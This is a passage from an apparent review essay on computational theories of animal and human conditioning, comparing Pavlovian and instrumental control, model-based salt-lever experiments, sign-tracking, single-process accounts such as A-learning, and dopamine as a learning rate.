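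Dorfman and Gershman start L at 0.5, which makes the Pavlovian weight w about 0.62. Suppose a person holds still, and the instrumental prediction of a win is 0.8 while the Pavlovian one is 0.5. A win changes L by log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47, and a failure to win changes it by log(0.5/0.2) = +0.92. If the true chance of a win is 0.8, L changes by about −0.19 per trial on average. If the predictions stayed constant, ten such trials would take L to about −1.4 and w to about 0.19. Suppose instead that the action makes no difference and the true chance is 0.5, but luck has moved the instrumental prediction to 0.6 while the Pavlovian one is still 0.5. L then rises by an average of 0.02 per trial, so w slowly grows.

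An online experiment tested this with wins but no losses. People had to press for one shape and hold still for another, and the correct response gave a win 75% of the time. A third shape set the degree of control. In the low-control version, it gave a win half the time whether people pressed or held still, while in the high-control version, pressing gave a win 80% of the time. The first two shapes were the same in both versions, and the measure was how much better people did on the one that required pressing than on the one that required holding still.

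This bias towards pressing was larger under low control in both experiments (185 and 129 people), and it shrank with practice, as the model predicts. But the differences between the versions were small and only just statistically significant, and the analyses excluded nearly a third of recruits for responding too inaccurately. The third shape was also rewarded more in the high-control version. Dorfman and Gershman reply that extra reward for pressing should have increased the bias there, but it was smaller.

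Later evidence is mixed. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021) report in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* that a rhythm in frontal brain activity followed the model's estimate of controllability, and that the estimate predicted Pavlovian responses. However, *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* (2023) reports that when people lost control over wins and losses for part of a task, their Pavlovian bias unexpectedly decreased, though electrical brain stimulation counteracted the decrease.

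*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) criticises the measure of controllability because it can fluctuate considerably even when the true controllability stays the same. It proposes a weight that depends on how uncertain the outcomes are. This weight is steadier, but it cannot distinguish an outcome that nobody can control from one that is merely hard to predict.

Pigeons are a difficult case for the controllability account. When a peck cancels the food, the bird has complete control over whether it eats, so L should fall, w should approach 0 and the pecking should stop. This prediction fits the 2006 pigeon results but not the 1969 results. Dorfman and Gershman leave extending their model to such cases for future work.

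Besides choosing between two predictions, their model has to assume that expected reward counts in favour of pressing and not of holding still. Without this assumption, people with little control would respond at random rather than press too much, because the Pavlovian prediction, like any state value, favours neither response. Controllability may explain how strong the Pavlovian influence is, but the built-in link between reward and action is a separate assumption.

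### Cooperation instead of a contest

Planning may select habits rather than compete with them for each action. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that practice joins single actions into sequences, and that a planner then chooses between these sequences and single actions. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, for whom putting the teabag in the pot, adding water and pouring the tea become one action, "make tea". Once the person chooses it, the steps follow automatically.

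This gives another explanation of people's choices in the two-step task. Suppose a person chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, presses the left key and wins. If "A, then left" has become a single unit, the person may repeat it by choosing A again. This second choice of A looks model-free, although no stored value for A produced it.

The two explanations differ in what they predict about the next key press. If the person repeats A as part of a sequence, the left key should follow even if the pink screen appears this time. If A and the second choice are separate decisions, we can't infer from a habitual first choice whether the second will be habitual. Dezfouli and Balleine tested this difference with a two-stage task and interpreted their results as evidence for sequences.

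Sequences explain less easily why a rat starts to press for spoiled food, because a planner that chooses "press and collect" for its outcome should stop choosing it once the outcome is bad. Balleine and Dezfouli's later version, which the editorial describes, addresses this by letting a familiar cue trigger the response directly as well as bring its outcome to mind, so the response depends on both the direct trigger and the evaluation of the outcome. Sequences also don't easily explain the 1995 chain experiment, in which rats performed the first action and then often left out the second. An automatic sequence should run to the end, though those rats may not have practised long enough to form one.

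In Perez and Dickinson's 2020 theory, the two systems add their outputs. The goal-directed part grows with the correlation between the rate of pressing and the rate of reward. The habitual part grows through prediction errors when a reward closely follows a press. For example, if ratio training gives one rat a goal-directed strength of 0.5 and a habit strength of 0.4, and interval training gives another rat 0.1 and 0.4, their totals before devaluation are 0.9 and 0.5. If devaluation removes the whole goal-directed part, both rats are left with 0.4. This matches the partial drop in the 1983 experiment.

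If the planner alone controlled the ratio-trained rat's pressing, devaluation should have stopped it almost completely. The partial drop is therefore easier to explain if the two systems' outputs add together, but it doesn't rule out a contest in which only one system controls each press. The planner might control some presses and the store others, or the planner might control pressing in some rats and the store in others. Either would produce the same partial drop in the group average.

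Some evidence from people supports the part of the theory about correlation. In *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate and reward rate* (2020), people performed alike on two kinds of interval schedule that had equivalent correlations but gave each response a different chance of reward. A learner that relied only on how often a response was rewarded should have performed differently on the two schedules.

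Recent work with rats does not settle whether the systems compete on uncertainty or add their contributions together. In a 2025 experiment, rats became insensitive to devaluation on a rich schedule but not on a lean one. This fits the uncertainty model if the rich schedule gave the store more rewards to learn from. But *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* explains these results mainly by correlation, and acknowledges that they differ from earlier findings on long training with two levers. If the systems compete on uncertainty, extra information about the food's value can return control to the planner. In the additive theory, the same information could change only the goal-directed part, and the habit would keep its strength.

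## Looking ahead within classical conditioning

In most models of how the Pavlovian and instrumental systems share control, only the instrumental system plans. The Pavlovian system influences behaviour through one number, the value of the signal, learned from past rewards. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, observe that modellers have typically assumed Pavlovian prediction is model-free in this way. They think this assumption is wrong, mainly because of experiments with salt.

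Rats normally dislike very salty water, but a shortage of salt makes them seek it out. The shortage also changes how they respond to signals for salt. The first time Berridge and Schulkin's rats lacked salt, they preferred a taste that had previously accompanied it. Stouffer and White (2005) found a similar effect with places in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*. They let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in the one next to it, on alternate days. In a test with nothing to drink, rats short of salt preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters reversed the rats' needs, the preferences reversed too.

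These results leave open whether the signal itself becomes attractive or only shows the rat where it might find relief. They also don't show whether a new need can overcome a strong learned dislike.

### A lever that predicts disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into rats' mouths through an implanted tube. Before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. A second lever on the opposite wall, paired with a different sound, came before sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by neither solution. The rats could neither earn nor avoid the squirts, so the procedure was purely classical. All 12 rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against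 the wall opposite the salt lever.

After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever the first time it appeared, and they pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever.

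The rats did not taste the salt again until after this test, when they reacted to it mostly as they would to a pleasant taste. Some days later, when their salt balance had recovered, the lever lost most of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution since.

Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rats showed no new interest in the third lever.

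### Why a stored value fails

Suppose training leaves the salt lever with a stored value of −1, the sugar lever with 1 and the third lever with 0. When the salt lever first appears in the test, its stored value hasn't changed, so the rat should retreat. Later presentations without salt would move that value towards 0, to about −0.35 after ten presentations with a learning rate of 0.1. Extinction could therefore eventually make the rat indifferent to the lever, but never attracted to it.

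The need for salt might instead change all the stored values at once. It could multiply them, as a general increase in excitement might, or add the same amount to each. The table compares these ideas with a calculation that first works out which outcome the lever predicts and then uses that outcome's current value.

| How the rat values a lever when short of salt | Salt lever | Sugar lever | Third lever |
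|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stored value × 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stored value + 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Present worth of the predicted outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What the rats did | Approached | Approached as before | Ignored it |

Only the last calculation fits the behaviour towards all three levers. To make that calculation, the rat must have learned that this lever leads to salt, not just to something bad.

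An earlier model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, gets the right answer by adjusting the stored value with a factor κ (kappa), which represents the current state of the brain and body:

Present value of the signal = r + log κ + γV(next)

If r is −1, V(next) is 0 and κ is about 7.4, then log κ is 2 and the signal's value becomes 1. Another version multiplies r by κ, which can't turn a negative value into a positive one unless κ is negative. But the learner has to apply this κ to the salt lever and not to the others, so it needs to know which outcome each lever predicts. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the model describes the change in value without explaining how the brain produces it.

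### What kind of model?

Their own account uses the same kind of calculation as a planner. Let m be the animal's state of need, r(s, m) the worth of whatever happens in situation s to an animal with that need, and T(s, s′) the probability that s′ follows s. Then

V(s, m) = r(s, m) + γ Σ T(s, s′) V(s′, m)

The sum runs over the situations that might come next. When m changes, every r changes too, but T stays the same. Unlike the instrumental version, the calculation includes no choice of action. The rat works out what is coming, and the value then triggers an inborn response such as approach.

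The difficulty is finding the value of r(salt, short of salt), because the rats had never tasted salt in that state. A planner that relies on remembered experience would have only memories of disgust. Dayan and Berridge admit that nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm for this step. An inborn evaluation of salt, like the hard-wired route in Dayan's 2001 model, would provide this value. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* places such an evaluation in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where innate circuits could respond differently to the same prediction of salt depending on what the body needs.

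Looking ahead may need only a very simple mechanism. Dayan and Berridge cite an experiment by Wirsig and Grill in which rats whose neocortex had been removed still revalued what they had learned about salt. Dayan and Berridge suggest that stimulus substitution is the simplest form of model, since a signal that evokes some of the sensory qualities of salt already predicts an outcome rather than a value. On this reading, a "model-based" prediction can be a single link from lever to salt, without any search through a series of future events. Pavlovian prediction often seems to stop at one link, since responses learned by second-order conditioning tend to persist after the food is devalued.

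The results may not require even a single link. In *Reward Bases* (2024), a model-free learner stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by its bodily state. In a simple version, the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1. The weight on that value is −1 for a normal rat and 1 for a rat short of salt, so the lever's total value changes from −1 to 1 as soon as the rat runs short of salt. The learner gives the same answer as Dayan and Berridge's calculation without ever predicting an event.

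The salt experiments therefore rule out a single stored value, but not several. Other experiments are harder to explain with several values. Rats that became ill after sugar disliked water more during a tone that had predicted sugar, even though their bodily needs had not changed. To show this effect, a learner that relied on stored values would need a separate value for sugar, and illness would have to change that value's weight. A learner with a separate value for every flavour would come close to representing the outcome itself.

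Dayan and Berridge also have to explain why some signals keep their effect after the outcome has lost its value. They suggest that long training can make the representation of the outcome less specific, a process they call defocusing. A person who smells cooking in the street may feel hungry without knowing what the food is. If a rat's prediction has changed from "sugar pellet" to "something tasty", making sugar pellets unpleasant might not affect that prediction.

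That idea weakens the usual test, since a response that survives devaluation could still depend on a vague model. It is also too convenient if theorists apply it after seeing the results. Dayan and Berridge propose testing whether the response changes with information from outside the original training, as it should if it depends on a model, even a vague one. For example, a newspaper report that street food in London is unhygienic might make the smell less tempting in London but not elsewhere, a difference that a stored value alone could not produce.

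### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Sign-trackers approach a lever that signals food, while goal-trackers go to the food tray. Both respond when the lever appears, so both have learned that it predicts food.

Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *A selective role for dopamine in reward learning*, measured dopamine in sign-trackers and goal-trackers. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the dopamine response should move from the food to the lever as any rat learns. It did in sign-trackers, but in goal-trackers the food continued to produce a response throughout training. A drug that blocks dopamine receptors also prevented rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track.

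The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* takes this pattern as evidence that dopamine makes signals attractive rather than encoding prediction errors. Lesaint (2014), in *Modelling animal conditioning with factored representations in dual-learning systems*, shows that a prediction error can produce the same pattern if it concerns individual objects instead of whole situations. His model, which is related to the one that reproduced both pigeon experiments, combines a model-based learner that evaluates situations with a model-free learner that stores a value for each feature, such as the lever or the tray. These values draw the animal towards the features.

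Unlike the lever, the tray stays in view between trials, when no food comes. Suppose this keeps the tray's stored value at 0.5, while the lever, which appears only before food, reaches 1. The feature learner then favours the lever by 0.5. Suppose also that the model-based learner favours the tray by 0.1, because a rat already at the tray can eat sooner. If the feature learner has weight ω and the model-based learner has weight 1 − ω, the two preferences balance when 0.1(1 − ω) = 0.5ω, at an ω of about 0.17. Rats with a higher ω will mostly sign-track, and rats with a lower ω will mostly goal-track.

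The same numbers reproduce the dopamine results if the error concerns the feature that the rat attends to. The table leaves out discounting.

| Rat | Error when the lever appears | Error when the food arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-tracker, attending to the lever | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Goal-tracker, attending to the tray | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Blocking dopamine would stop learning in the feature learner but not in the model-based one, so rats could still learn to goal-track. The explanation also predicts that hiding the tray between trials would raise its value and lead more rats to go to it. Lesaint simulated this change as well.

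The dependence on dopamine is less clear-cut than this suggests. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) reports that rats need D1 dopamine receptors to learn both responses, but need D2 receptors only to learn to sign-track. However, this study compared a lever with a clicking sound, which sends rats to the tray, rather than comparing two kinds of rat.

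If sign-tracking comes from stored values, it should persist after the food is devalued. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* (2019) cites three studies in which sign-trackers were less sensitive to devaluation than goal-trackers, and a more recent study that contests this finding.

The salt lever is a bigger problem for Lesaint's model. The rats in that experiment approached and gnawed the lever as sign-trackers do, but their response changed as soon as their need for salt changed. A feature learner would still have assigned the lever a negative value. Robinson and Berridge had classified most of their rats beforehand and found that the lever attracted former goal-trackers as much as former sign-trackers, although the apparatus delivered the solution straight into the mouth, so the goal-trackers had no tray to visit. Sign-tracking may therefore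 depend on stored values in some experiments and on a predicted outcome in others.

### Two responses to one picture

People can show both kinds of Pavlovian response to the same signal. In *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* (2023), Pool, Pauli and colleagues taught 29 people that each of four pictures usually came before a video of a sweet or salty snack on the left or right of the screen. A fifth picture usually meant no snack. When a picture predicted a snack, people's pupils were wider than after the fifth picture, and people looked towards the side where the snack would appear.

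The participants then ate one of the snacks until they found it less pleasant. In the test, black patches hid the videos so that nobody could relearn the pictures' value. The pupil response shrank more for pictures of the devalued snack than for the others, but there was no clear evidence of such a change in where people looked. Pool and colleagues had found the same difference between the two measures in an earlier study.

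A response that ignores the outcome's worth need not come from a stored value, so the gaze may not be model-free even if the pupil response is model-based. Knowing that a snack will appear on the left is part of a model of the task, and that knowledge stays correct when the snack is no longer appetising. People also had a reason to keep looking there, because the experimenters had asked them to detect the video's location as fast as possible during training.

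The brain scans also did not fit the simple scheme. Activity in the ventral striatum followed reward prediction errors, which theorists associate with model-free learning, yet this region appeared to be sensitive to devaluation. Other regions responded to surprising events regardless of their value, as a learner building a model would need to do, but these regions appeared to be insensitive to devaluation.

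A newer experiment with rats supports the first of these findings. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core. Once the rats had eaten enough, a food cue triggered less dopamine release, even before it was paired again with the devalued food. A prediction error based on one stored value would not have changed so quickly, but separate values weighted by need could explain the result.

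### Four combinations

Classical conditioning therefore need not be model-free, at least if "model-free" means relying on a single stored value. Dayan and Berridge set out classical versus instrumental and model-free versus model-based in a two-by-two table, and there is an experimental example of each combination.

| | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlovian | A signal for another signal keeps its effect after the food has lost its value | A lever that predicts salt attracts a rat as soon as the rat needs salt |
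| Instrumental | An overtrained rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants | A moderately trained rat presses less once illness has spoiled the food |

Four kinds of behaviour need not come from four systems. The model-free examples are the least certain, because a habit may not involve values at all and a persistent signal may depend on a vague model.

Whether the two model-based cells share a system is harder to decide. Rats that need salt approach a signal for it at once, but instrumental actions often change only after incentive learning. In one test that the blog post describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When they were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Dopamine also seems to play a different role in each cell,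 since drugs that block it weaken the motivating effect of Pavlovian signals but not incentive learning.

However, these experiments differ in more than the type of conditioning. The salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew, while the thirsty rats had to press, walk to the magazine and open a flap. According to the blog post, much of the contrast comes from these extra steps, and neither distinction in the table is likely to be basic to the brain. The rats' needs also differed, and evolution may have prepared rats for a shortage of salt in a way that doesn't extend to sugar water. A fair comparison would keep the need, outcome and delay the same and change only whether the rat has to act.

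Dayan and Berridge allow that a single model might guide behaviour by two routes. An instrumental prediction has to include what the action causes, which adds uncertainty, so a stored value might outweigh it more easily than a Pavlovian prediction. They suggest interfering with the prefrontal cortex's input to the dopamine neurons and checking whether a need for salt still changes how rats respond to the lever. If it does, as results from rats without a neocortex give some reason to expect, the Pavlovian calculation can't depend on the cortical planning that researchers usually associate with goal-directed action.

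## The case for a single learning process

A theory with two controllers and a rule for dividing control between them is complicated, and some researchers think one learning process would be enough. A single-process theory has to explain why built-in responses can persist even when they deprive the animal of food, and why some responses change as soon as an outcome gains or loses value, before the animal has had any new experience with it.

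### The moment the food arrives

When a pellet drops into a rat's chamber, the rat is sensing some stimuli and doing something, and nothing at that moment shows whether a timer or a lever press released the pellet. Donahoe (2014), in *Evocation of Behavioral Change by the Reinforcer is the Critical Event*, argues that if learning depends on what happens at such moments, classical and instrumental procedures must engage the same process.

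On this view, each delivery of food strengthens whatever stimuli and responses came just before it. The two procedures have different effects over time because different events reliably precede the food. Pavlov's dog hears the metronome before every feeding but may be doing anything when the food comes. A rat that works for pellets always presses the lever just before the food comes, but what it sees and hears may vary.

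Donahoe thinks terminology has hidden the similarity between classical and instrumental conditioning. Psychologists call a light before food a conditioned stimulus in classical procedures and a discriminative stimulus in instrumental ones. Experimenters who count lever presses also rarely measure the rat's salivation.

Timing alone can't be enough for learning, because an animal learns little about a light that accompanies a tone that already signals food. Guerra and Silva, in *Learning processes and the neural analysis of conditioning*, describe Donahoe and Palmer's 1994 proposal that an animal learns from food only if the food changes what the animal is doing. Donahoe and Palmer call this change a behavioural discrepancy. If the tone already makes a dog salivate, the food changes little, so the dog learns little about the light. The discrepancy has the same role as the prediction error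 δ, but it is a difference between two behaviours instead of two amounts of reward.

In 2004, Donahoe and Vegas used swallowing in pigeons to test whether conditioning depends on when the signal comes relative to the response. A pigeon starts swallowing several hundred milliseconds after water enters its mouth and continues for several seconds, so the experimenters could present a signal after the water but before the swallowing. The birds learned to respond to the signal even though it came too late to predict the water. Conditioning occurred whenever the signal came before the swallowing or overlapped with it.

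Pavlov's dog never came to respond to a bell that rang after the food. This is harder to explain, because the dog was presumably still salivating when the bell rang. Donahoe could reply that the food had already changed the dog's behaviour by then, but the pigeons learned even when the signal overlapped only with swallowing.

Paralysed animals can learn without making the response, which is another difficulty. Donahoe answers that evolution selected the brain's learning mechanisms because they usually accompany a change in behaviour, but that they can now work without one. This is plausible, but it means experimenters cannot always observe the event that is supposed to cause learning.

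Guerra and Silva suggest that, in the brain, dopamine signals the discrepancy. They also report that in *Aplysia*, a sea slug, both kinds of conditioning converge on the same motor neuron. This is weaker evidence for a single learning process than it sounds, because two separate processes could produce a movement through the same neuron.

Donahoe does not claim that the neural mechanisms of the two kinds of conditioning are identical. In mammals, instrumental learning has to involve the cortex because any of the animal's actions might be the one that earns food, while lower brain structures are enough for many classical responses. The delay before food is also usually longer after a lever press than after a signal. In simulations by Donahoe and Burgos, conditioning failed unless the network had extra systems to bridge that delay.

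The principle does not clearly predict whether pigeons will keep pecking at a light when pecking cancels their food. When a bird doesn't peck, food follows the light and makes the bird peck, which should strengthen the link from light to pecking. But the food also follows whatever the bird was doing instead, such as turning away, and should strengthen that too.

The force-fed chicks are a clearer problem. They pecked at the light that signaled food, although food placed in their beaks had not made them peck, so there was no pecking response to transfer to the light.

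Outcome devaluation seems to require a link between the lever press and the food, which the principle does not include. *Behavior analysis and revaluation*, by Donahoe and Burgos, discusses the usual inference that rats must have learned such a link if they press less after the food is devalued. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *Behavior analysis and revaluation*, Donahoe and Burgos reproduced the effect in a simulated neural network that had no such link. The inference is therefore not conclusive. But a full explanation would also have to cover Adams and Dickinson's comparison, in which both groups of rats had been ill and differed only in which food they had learned to avoid.

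If Donahoe is right, the two procedures engage the same learning process. The procedures themselves still differ, and we still need to explain why some responses are easier to condition to a signal than others.

### Two values and a choice rule

Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020), in *A-learning*, set out a single-process theory in three equations. Suppose an animal in situation s performs behaviour b and then finds itself in situation s′. It updates the value of the situation, w(s), and the value of responding to s with b, written v(s→b):

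w(s) ← w(s) + αw[u(s′) + w(s′) − w(s)]

v(s→b) ← v(s→b) + αv[u(s′) + w(s′) − v(s→b)]

Here u(s′) is the inborn value of what comes next, such as food or pain, and αw and αv are learning rates. The stimulus value w is a state value without discounting. The response value v is like a Q-value, except that its update uses w as the value of the next situation.

The probability of each behaviour depends only on the response values:

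Pr(s→b) = exp[βv(s→b)] / Σ exp[βv(s→b′)]

The sum covers everything the animal could do in that situation, and β sets how strongly it prefers the behaviour with the highest value. Stimulus values affect behaviour only by changing response values.

Instrumental learning follows. Suppose food is worth 5, β is 1, and a rat can either press a lever for food or groom. The value of pressing approaches 5 while the value of grooming stays at 0, so the rat comes to press about 99% of the time. If the rat must first pull a chain to make the lever available, the lever gains a stimulus value, which then rewards pulling the chain.

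The equations also explain why free rewards reduce pressing, as they did in Hammond's experiment. Suppose pressing is worth 4 and everything else is worth 0, so the rat presses 98% of the time. If free rewards raise the value of everything else to 3, pressing falls to 73%, even though it is still worth 4.

But this explanation is incomplete. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats pressed less when the free food matched the food they earned than when it differed. In A-learning, two equally valuable foods should have the same effect, because the learner stores only their value.

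### How the pigeon comes to peck

In autoshaping, food follows whatever the pigeon does, so all its behaviours gain the same value. With ten behaviours to choose from, it would peck only 10% of the time. Ghirlanda and colleagues therefore assume that evolution has favoured some responses, either in learning or in choice. The table uses the same parameter values as before, with food worth 5 and β normally 1.

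| Advantage given to pecking | Value of pecking | Value of each of nine other behaviours | Chance of a peck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10% |
| Only pecking can gain value | 5 | 0 | 94% |
| β is 2 for pecking | 5 | 5 | 94% |
| A fixed bonus of 3 in the choice | 5 | 5 | 69% |

The learning rate can also depend on the combination of signal, response and outcome. Ghirlanda and colleagues use this to reproduce Holland's finding that rats responded differently to a tone and a light that both signalled food.

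They admit these settings may look ad hoc, but argue that the settings reflect how evolution has organised each species' behaviour. That defence would be stronger if someone measured them in one experiment and used them to predict the results of another. Otherwise the model can fit almost any response.

A-learning also makes a prediction that is easier to test. The gaps between responses should be long early in training, because a response gains value only when the animal makes it. In 2019, Ghirlanda and Enquist found that records from pigeons, rabbits and rats fitted this prediction better than the idea that the response grows stronger on every trial. The paralysed dogs are evidence against A-learning, although Ghirlanda and colleagues do not regard experiments that prevent the response as decisive.

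Dayan and colleagues' 2006 model makes a different prediction, because its push to peck equals the value of the light, which grows whether or not the bird pecks. An experimenter could compare the two models by pairing the light with food while a barrier keeps the bird from the key. Once the barrier is removed, a bird that follows the 2006 model should peck readily from the start, while one that learns by A-learning should first have to learn the value of pecking.

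A-learning can also keep a bird pecking for a while when pecks cancel the food. Suppose the light stays on after a peck and is worth 2, because food still follows it when the bird holds back. The value of pecking then approaches 2, because a peck leads to the light. Holding back earns food, and its value eventually approaches 5, but Ghirlanda and colleagues make the bird learn this slowly in their simulations, at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. After 20 rewards, the learned value of holding back is only 0.9, so the bird still prefers to peck. After 100 rewards, it is 3.2, and the bird prefers to hold back.

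The simulations cover 50 trials, while some of Williams and Williams's pigeons kept pecking for more than 1,000. A-learning can produce lasting pecking if pecking has a large permanent bonus or if the bird can't learn the value of not pecking. Both conditions build in a preference for pecking, which the theory of a Pavlovian system was meant to explain.

The results of the two pigeon experiments also differ in the opposite direction from what A-learning predicts. If a peck turns off the light, the light can't reward the peck, so pecking should fade sooner. But the birds kept pecking in the 1969 experiment, where a peck turned off the light, and almost stopped in the 2006 experiment, where the light stayed on. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this does not refute the model.

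A-learning removes the separate Pavlovian learning process but keeps the difference between built-in and freely chosen responses as a matter of degree. The learner's behaviour is purely instrumental when the settings are the same for every response, and becomes more Pavlovian the more they favour particular responses to particular signals.

### Learning what is good but not what comes next

An A-learner that hears a tone before sugar learns that the tone is good, but not that sugar is coming. Ghirlanda and colleagues acknowledge that their theory has no associations between stimuli, or between a response and the stimulus it produces, which makes devaluation the hardest test for the theory.

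When a rat becomes ill after eating pellets, the stimulus value of the pellets falls, but the value of pressing the lever does not change until a press leads to something whose value has changed. In a test where pressing earns no pellets, the rat should therefore press as much as a rat that still likes them. Adams found this in 1980 after pairing pellets with illness once. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson used three pairings and found that pressing fell immediately.

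Ghirlanda and colleagues suggest that the illness may have made the chamber itself unpleasant, since Adams and Dickinson had given the rats their bad experience with the food in the same chamber they used for the test. A press that led only to more time in the chamber would then lose value, and pressing would fall from the second press onwards.

But the control rats had been ill too, so the chamber should have been equally unpleasant for them. The suggestion works only if the shared cue was specific to the earned food, such as a trace of its smell. Ghirlanda and colleagues also concede that shared cues are harder to identify in other experiments. In one, rats that had learned to avoid a food in their home cage ran more slowly towards a place where they used to find it.

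Their account implies that devaluation cannot affect the first press. This is hard to check because published results usually combine many presses. In *Within-session decrement of the emission of licking bursts following reward devaluation*, D'Aquila and Galistu (2017) replaced a 10% sugar solution with a 2% one, and rats started fewer bursts of licking only after contact with the weaker solution. This result seems to fit the account, but a planner would have behaved the same way, since nothing had warned the rats of the change.

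*Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* provides a closer test. After devaluation, neurons that normally responded to a food cue responded less within the first five unrewarded trials. But this result is an average over the five trials, so it can't rule out learning that began with the first one.

The salt experiment is stronger evidence against A-learning, because the rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared after they became short of salt. In A-learning, the lever's stored value and the value of approaching it would both still have been negative. The inborn value of salt can depend on the animal's needs, but the learner uses it only when salt arrives. Ghirlanda and colleagues leave motivation for later work and mention that need might change β, but a larger β would only make the rat avoid the lever more.

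A-learning explains gradual changes better. If an outcome becomes bad, one experience can change the value of the last response before it, but the response before that needs at least two, and the one before that three. This could explain why the last action in a chain is often the first to change after illness. It does not explain why sated rats performed the last action less often even before they had eaten any pellets while sated.

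The choice rule can also explain habits. Suppose a rat can press or do one other thing worth 0. If pressing is worth 3, the rat presses 95% of the time. A rat trained further, until pressing is worth 6, presses only slightly more often, 99.8% of the time. If the value of pressing then falls by 3 for both rats, the less trained one presses 50% of the time and the more trained one still presses 95%. The more trained rat would seem to be acting out of habit, although both learned by the same process. A-learning therefore does not need a separate habit system, but it also has no way to plan.

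### Mice that get the water anyway

A mouse in a classical procedure can change how soon it drinks the water, even though it can't change when the water arrives. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) trained thirsty mice whose heads were held still. A tone sounded for half a second, and one second later the mouse got a drop of sweetened water whatever it had done. About 10% of the drops came without a tone. The main analysis covered the first 800 trials for nine mice.

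The mice took less and less time to collect the water. They began to lick before it arrived and reacted faster when it came. Coddington and colleagues also recorded body movements, whisking, pupil size and nose movements. A statistical model that combined preparation and reaction accounted for 69% of the variation in collection time, compared with 51% for preparation alone and 46% for reaction alone.

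These improvements suggest that the mice were learning a policy directly. A policy learner adjusts its tendency to act according to how well it performs, without first learning the tone's value. Coddington and colleagues fitted a policy learner and a value learner, with the same number of adjustable parameters, to how much each mouse licked before the water came. The policy learner fitted better by an average of about 253 log-likelihood units.

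That comparison favours policy learning, but it gives the two learners different information. The policy learner uses the delay before the mouse drinks, while the value learner uses the reward. A value learner that took account of when the mouse drank might have done better.

Coddington and colleagues then built a more detailed model called ACTR, in which a neural network controls licking. Its performance measure falls as the delay before drinking grows. A delay of t milliseconds costs 1 − e^(−t/500), which is 0.18 for a tenth of a second and 0.86 for a full second. The network's internal connections, which produce licking in anticipation, change by this rule:

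Change = η × β × e × performance error

Here η is a basic learning rate, and e measures how much the connection has recently affected the network's activity. The performance error is positive when a trial goes better than recent ones and negative when it goes worse. β is an extra learning rate that represents dopamine. Dopamine thus determines how much the mouse learns from a trial, but not whether licking becomes stronger or weaker.

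### When more dopamine leads to less licking

If a trial goes slightly worse than usual, with an error of −0.2, doubling β doubles the change away from what the mouse has just done. If dopamine were itself the error, an extra 0.3 would raise the error to +0.1 and strengthen the behaviour instead.

A mouse that is already licking when water arrives has little room to improve, so chance variations in its behavior mostly make its performance worse, whereas they mostly help a mouse that isn't licking yet. If dopamine sets the learning rate, extra dopamine should reduce later licking when given after trials with anticipatory licking, and increase it when given after trials without. If dopamine instead acts as ordinary reinforcement, a burst after licking should make the mouse lick more.

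Coddington and colleagues tested this by stimulating dopamine neurons with light for 150 milliseconds as the water arrived, which roughly doubled the natural response. They did this to five mice when they had licked in anticipation, and to six others when they hadn't. The mice stimulated after licking came to lick less before the water than the other six did.

Longer and much stronger bursts after licking had the opposite effect in four more mice, increasing their anticipatory licking. To explain this, Coddington and colleagues had to assume that very large bursts also act as a positive error. Their experiment therefore gives reason for caution about studies that use strong stimulation, but it does not show that dopamine never acts as an error signal.

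Natural differences between mice also fit the model. Mice with larger dopamine responses to water in the first 100 trials were slower to collect it at the end of training. We would not expect this if a larger response simply meant a larger error to learn from. Still, the evidence comes from small groups of mice in one task.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that mice with ten minutes between trials learned in about a tenth as many trials as mice with one minute between them. This is a further problem for models that learn from each trial. ACTR does not predict it, because its learning rate depends on what happens when the reward arrives, not on how long the mouse has waited since the last reward.

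Policy learning also does not easily explain responses that persist even though they prevent reward. Ghirlanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Patten and Rudy in which rats kept licking a tube although licking cancelled the sugar solution. A learner that adjusted its licking only by the results should have learned not to lick. In Coddington and colleagues' task, by contrast, licking early was also the best strategy, so the task could not distinguish a learned policy from a built-in response.

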